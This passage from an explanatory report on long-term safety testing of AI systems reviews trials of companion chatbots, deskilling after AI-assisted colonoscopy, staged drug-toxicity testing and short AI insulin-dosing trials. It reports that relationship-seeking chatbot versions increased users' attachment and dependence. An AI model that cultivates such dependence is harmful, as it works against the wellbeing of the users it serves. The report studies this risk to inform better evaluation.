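| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | Four weeks | Relationship-seeking models increased attachment without improving health |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | Two weeks, with a follow-up two weeks later | People without AI became slightly less lonely |

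Fang and colleagues asked participants to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or free conversations. People who used it longer were lonelier and more dependent at the end, and socialised less.

The voice groups were less dependent than the text group after the researchers adjusted for time spent. But people talked longer when the chatbot had a voice, so time spent was partly a result of the assignment, and adjusting for it weakens the benefit of randomising. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the small overall fall in loneliness could have been due to the chatbot, the season or something else.

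Kirk and colleagues solved part of this problem by controlling the dose. They found a pattern of internal activity that makes the open model Llama-3.1-70B friendlier and more personal, then added or subtracted it in measured amounts to create five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. Each participant in a representative sample of UK adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

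In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points. Sadness at the end of conversations grew by about two points a week across all versions. It grew faster with the warmer ones and averaged six points higher with them over the month. A developer who tested only one session would have seen most of the appeal but missed the growth in attachment.

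About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, one more person showed this pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional subjects, the figure was one in 11. Relationship-seeking therefore changed the candidate surrogate, but it had no measurable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being within the four-week trial. Either the harm takes longer to appear or the attachment is mostly harmless, and four weeks is too short to tell which.

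A second group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later. Warmer versions had no detectable effect on this group's wish for AI companionship, but increased it among people who talked every weekday. This is direct evidence that some effects need repeated exposure. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two groups, so comparisons between the groups are less reliable than comparisons within each group.

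Zhao and colleagues' trial has the advantage of studying people who already used AI routinely. It blocked their access to more than 30 AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the 14-day group became less lonely by about 0.1 standard deviations and reported more in-person contact. Two weeks after the block ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Emotional state and broader well-being did not change significantly.

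Most of these people used ChatGPT for work and information. Only 3.2% of the conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. A requirement based on emotional dependence could miss this loss of human contact, because a person can stop asking colleagues questions without feeling attached to the chatbot. The number of people someone talks to each week might be a better surrogate for that harm.

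The loneliness effect was larger in people with older accounts, but it didn't depend on how much they used AI each day. This fits a harm that builds up with the length of exposure, though people who signed up early may differ in other ways.

The trial has limitations. Participants knew whether they had lost access, and they reported their own loneliness. To join, they had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent people. At the later follow-up, 76% of the two-week group replied, compared with 66% of the one-day group, so dropout could have affected the result.

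Other evidence is more favourable to chatbots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a six-week study in which college students assigned a wellness companion had better well-being than students without it. In another study it describes, texting a companion every day reduced loneliness, though less than texting a randomly assigned person did. The pairs of people had met briefly beforehand, which somewhat favoured human contact in the comparison. A sensible requirement would therefore set a limit on harm for each product and not assume that less use is always better.

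### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Field data can cover longer periods and more cases than most trials, if someone recorded the right outcome before the system arrived. In a colonoscopy, for example, doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Hospitals routinely record the share of examinations in which doctors find at least one. AI can highlight possible adenomas on the screen.

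Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system. They compared only examinations done without the AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

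This is the loss of skill that the York guidance warned about, measured in experienced doctors after a few months. The detection rate is also a well-supported surrogate for cancer risk. In *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death*, Corley, Jensen and colleagues (2014) found that each additional percentage point in the detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer after the examination.

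The Polish study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. But a hospital that measured only AI-assisted examinations could have seen its detection rate rise while its doctors got worse at working alone. To detect this decline, the hospital has to remove the aid in some cases, much as Zhao and colleagues did with ChatGPT. An insulin manufacturer could similarly ask users to calculate a few doses by hand in a simulator each year.

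### Acute and chronic testing in medicine

Drug developers face the same conflict between short tests and long use, so they test in stages. They first look for acute toxicity, which is harm from one dose or a few doses over a short time. They then study chronic toxicity by giving animals the drug every day for months.

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators and companies, recommends in its *Guidance on Nonclinical Safety Studies* (2009) that animal studies generally last at least as long as the human trial they support. For human trials longer than six months, companies normally need results from six months of testing in rodents and nine months in another species.

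The guideline *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (ICH, 1994) sets out how many people should take a drug before it is approved for long-term use in conditions that aren't life-threatening. It recommends about 1,500 people in total, including 300 to 600 who take the drug for six months and at least 100 who take it for a year. If none of those 100 has a particular serious reaction, the company can be reasonably confident that the reaction affects no more than 3% of people in the first year. Because this assurance is modest and doesn't cover the second year, regulators also rely on monitoring after approval.

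A chatbot developer could test in stages, as drug developers do. It could simulate 30 days of conversation, then give volunteers the system for 30 days, and then follow a smaller group for a year while more people start using it. The simulation is the weakest stage because a simulated teenager has only the weaknesses that its designers gave it, whereas a rat in a drug test has a real liver that the drug can damage.

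Toxicologists also use high doses to make harm appear sooner. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that this approach could mislead a chatbot developer. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm model, at half the maximum dose, and weaker at the full dose, which people found off-putting. Testing an extremely affectionate chatbot might therefore make the ordinary version look safer than it is.

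### How long the insulin trials ran

For insulin, developers have a proven surrogate that they can measure in three months, so trials of AI-assisted dosing might be expected to use it. Most stopped earlier. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, found seven randomised trials published between 2020 and 2025:

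| System | People | Longest period of use | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that copies an existing controller | 15 | 20 hours | Time in range |
| Controller that adjusts for exercise | 25 | 76 hours | Time below 70 mg/dL |
| Dosing advice for hospital doctors | 149 | 5 days | Time in range |
| Closed-loop controller with a very small neural network | 6 | 7 days | Average glucose |
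| Voice assistant that adjusts a daily dose | 39 | 8 weeks | Time to the best dose, among others |
| Adaptive meal-dose calculator | 37 | 12 weeks | Daytime time in range |
| Adaptive dose adviser with safety alarms | 50 | 12 weeks | Time in range |

None of the trials reported a severe low, ketoacidosis or another serious event caused by AI dosing. But participants used the AI systems for at most about 25 person-years in total, no more than the 100 people who wore a controller for three months in the earlier example. That is far too little to rule out rare events. Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that follow-up was too short to assess complications of diabetes.

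Wu and colleagues looked only at type 1 diabetes, with a broader definition of AI, and found 11 trials, some of them the same. They say people judge safety first by severe low blood sugar and ketoacidosis, the two immediate harms. Yet most of the trials reported no safety outcomes, not even these two. Their text lists six such trials, and their table marks seven.

The longest trial compared AI dosing advice with doctors' advice over 24 weeks in people aged 10 to 21. HbA1c fell by 0.32 percentage points with the AI and 0.19 with the doctors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was long enough to test the insulin requirement, and its result is mildly reassuring about that system.

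In the trial of the adaptive meal-dose calculator, median HbA1c rose by 2 millimoles per mole over 12 weeks with the adaptive version and fell by 2 with the ordinary one, a gap of nearly 0.4 percentage points on the usual scale. The difference was not statistically significant, and only 17 people had complete HbA1c results. The calculator would fail the requirement in the first table because the trial did not come close to ruling out a rise of 0.3 percentage points, even though one could reasonably report that it found no harm.

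That doesn't mean the calculator causes kidney disease. It means that someone should have collected the other HbA1c samples.

### When evidence from an old version still applies

A long trial is much less useful if its results no longer apply after the next update. Drug makers have a partial solution to this problem. When a company changes how it makes a biological drug, ICH's *Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products* (2004) lets it rely on earlier clinical results if it can show that the new product is highly similar to the old one and that any differences shouldn't affect safety or effectiveness.

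For software, the equivalent is to run both versions on the same inputs and compare their outputs. The neural network tested for 20 hours was trained to copy an established controller, using about 4.5 million simulated days of that controller's decisions. Given identical inputs, the two differed by an average of 0.031 units of insulin an hour. Even if every difference were in the same direction, that would be about 0.7 units a day, or less than 2% for someone who needs 40 units a day. Long-term evidence about the original controller therefore probably applies to the copy.

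The seven-day trial shows why the direction of the differences matters. The small network in that trial replaced a larger algorithm, and 99% of its doses were within 0.0317 units of the original's. But a controller that doses every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and if each dose were too low by that amount, the user would get about nine units too little each day. The real differences may well cancel out, but the developers would need to report the average difference with its sign to show this. A short trial would then show whether small errors grow once the controller's own doses affect its next readings.

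Chatbots are harder to compare because no two versions give the same replies, and nobody knows which differences matter in the long run. A possible starting point comes from Kirk and colleagues, who scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking behaviour. The scores rose by almost one point a year. They also placed the models on the same scale as their five test versions. The median 2025 model fell at 0.28 on that scale, and attachment was strongest at 0.5.

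A developer could score each new version the same way. If the score stayed the same, the developer would have some reason to apply a long trial's findings about attachment to the new version. If the score moved towards 0.5, the developer would need to run a new trial, however good the version's other results were. This works only if relationship-seeking is the property that matters and results from Llama-3.1-70B hold for much more capable models, and both are uncertain. Each harm also needs its own evidence, because a stable score would be little help in judging, for example, whether people have stopped asking their colleagues for help.

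Some changes should prevent the old trial's results from carrying over, regardless of the comparison's outcome. If a chatbot gains a memory or a voice, or the developer starts offering it to children, the kind of exposure or the group exposed has changed, so the old trial didn't test the new requirement.

### The cost of waiting

Long tests can also hurt people by delaying a useful system. Suppose a new insulin controller prevents one severe low in every 20 years of use, and 100,000 people are waiting for it. Each year of delay then allows 5,000 severe lows. Waiting five years for results on eye disease would allow 25,000, while waiting three months for HbA1c results would allow 1,250. Because long trials have already established HbA1c as a surrogate for eye disease, companies can avoid the longer delay each time they test a new controller.

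Holding back a chatbot release leaves people on the old version, which may be worse. Waiting a year for each update would be hard to justify when the surrogate is this uncertain.

The developer can run the long test alongside the releases instead. It could keep a few thousand randomly chosen, consenting users on an older version for a year, changing it only for urgent safety fixes, while everyone else gets the updates. Comparing the two groups would measure the combined effect of all the other changes, including those too small to notice individually. It wouldn't reveal a harm that both groups share, so the developer would also need some people to stop using the chatbot for a while, as in Zhao and colleagues' trial.

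By the time the results arrive, the developer will have replaced most of the versions it tested. The required action therefore has to apply to whichever version is in use by then. Otherwise the developer can accept a bad result and do nothing, on the grounds that the version responsible is no longer in use.
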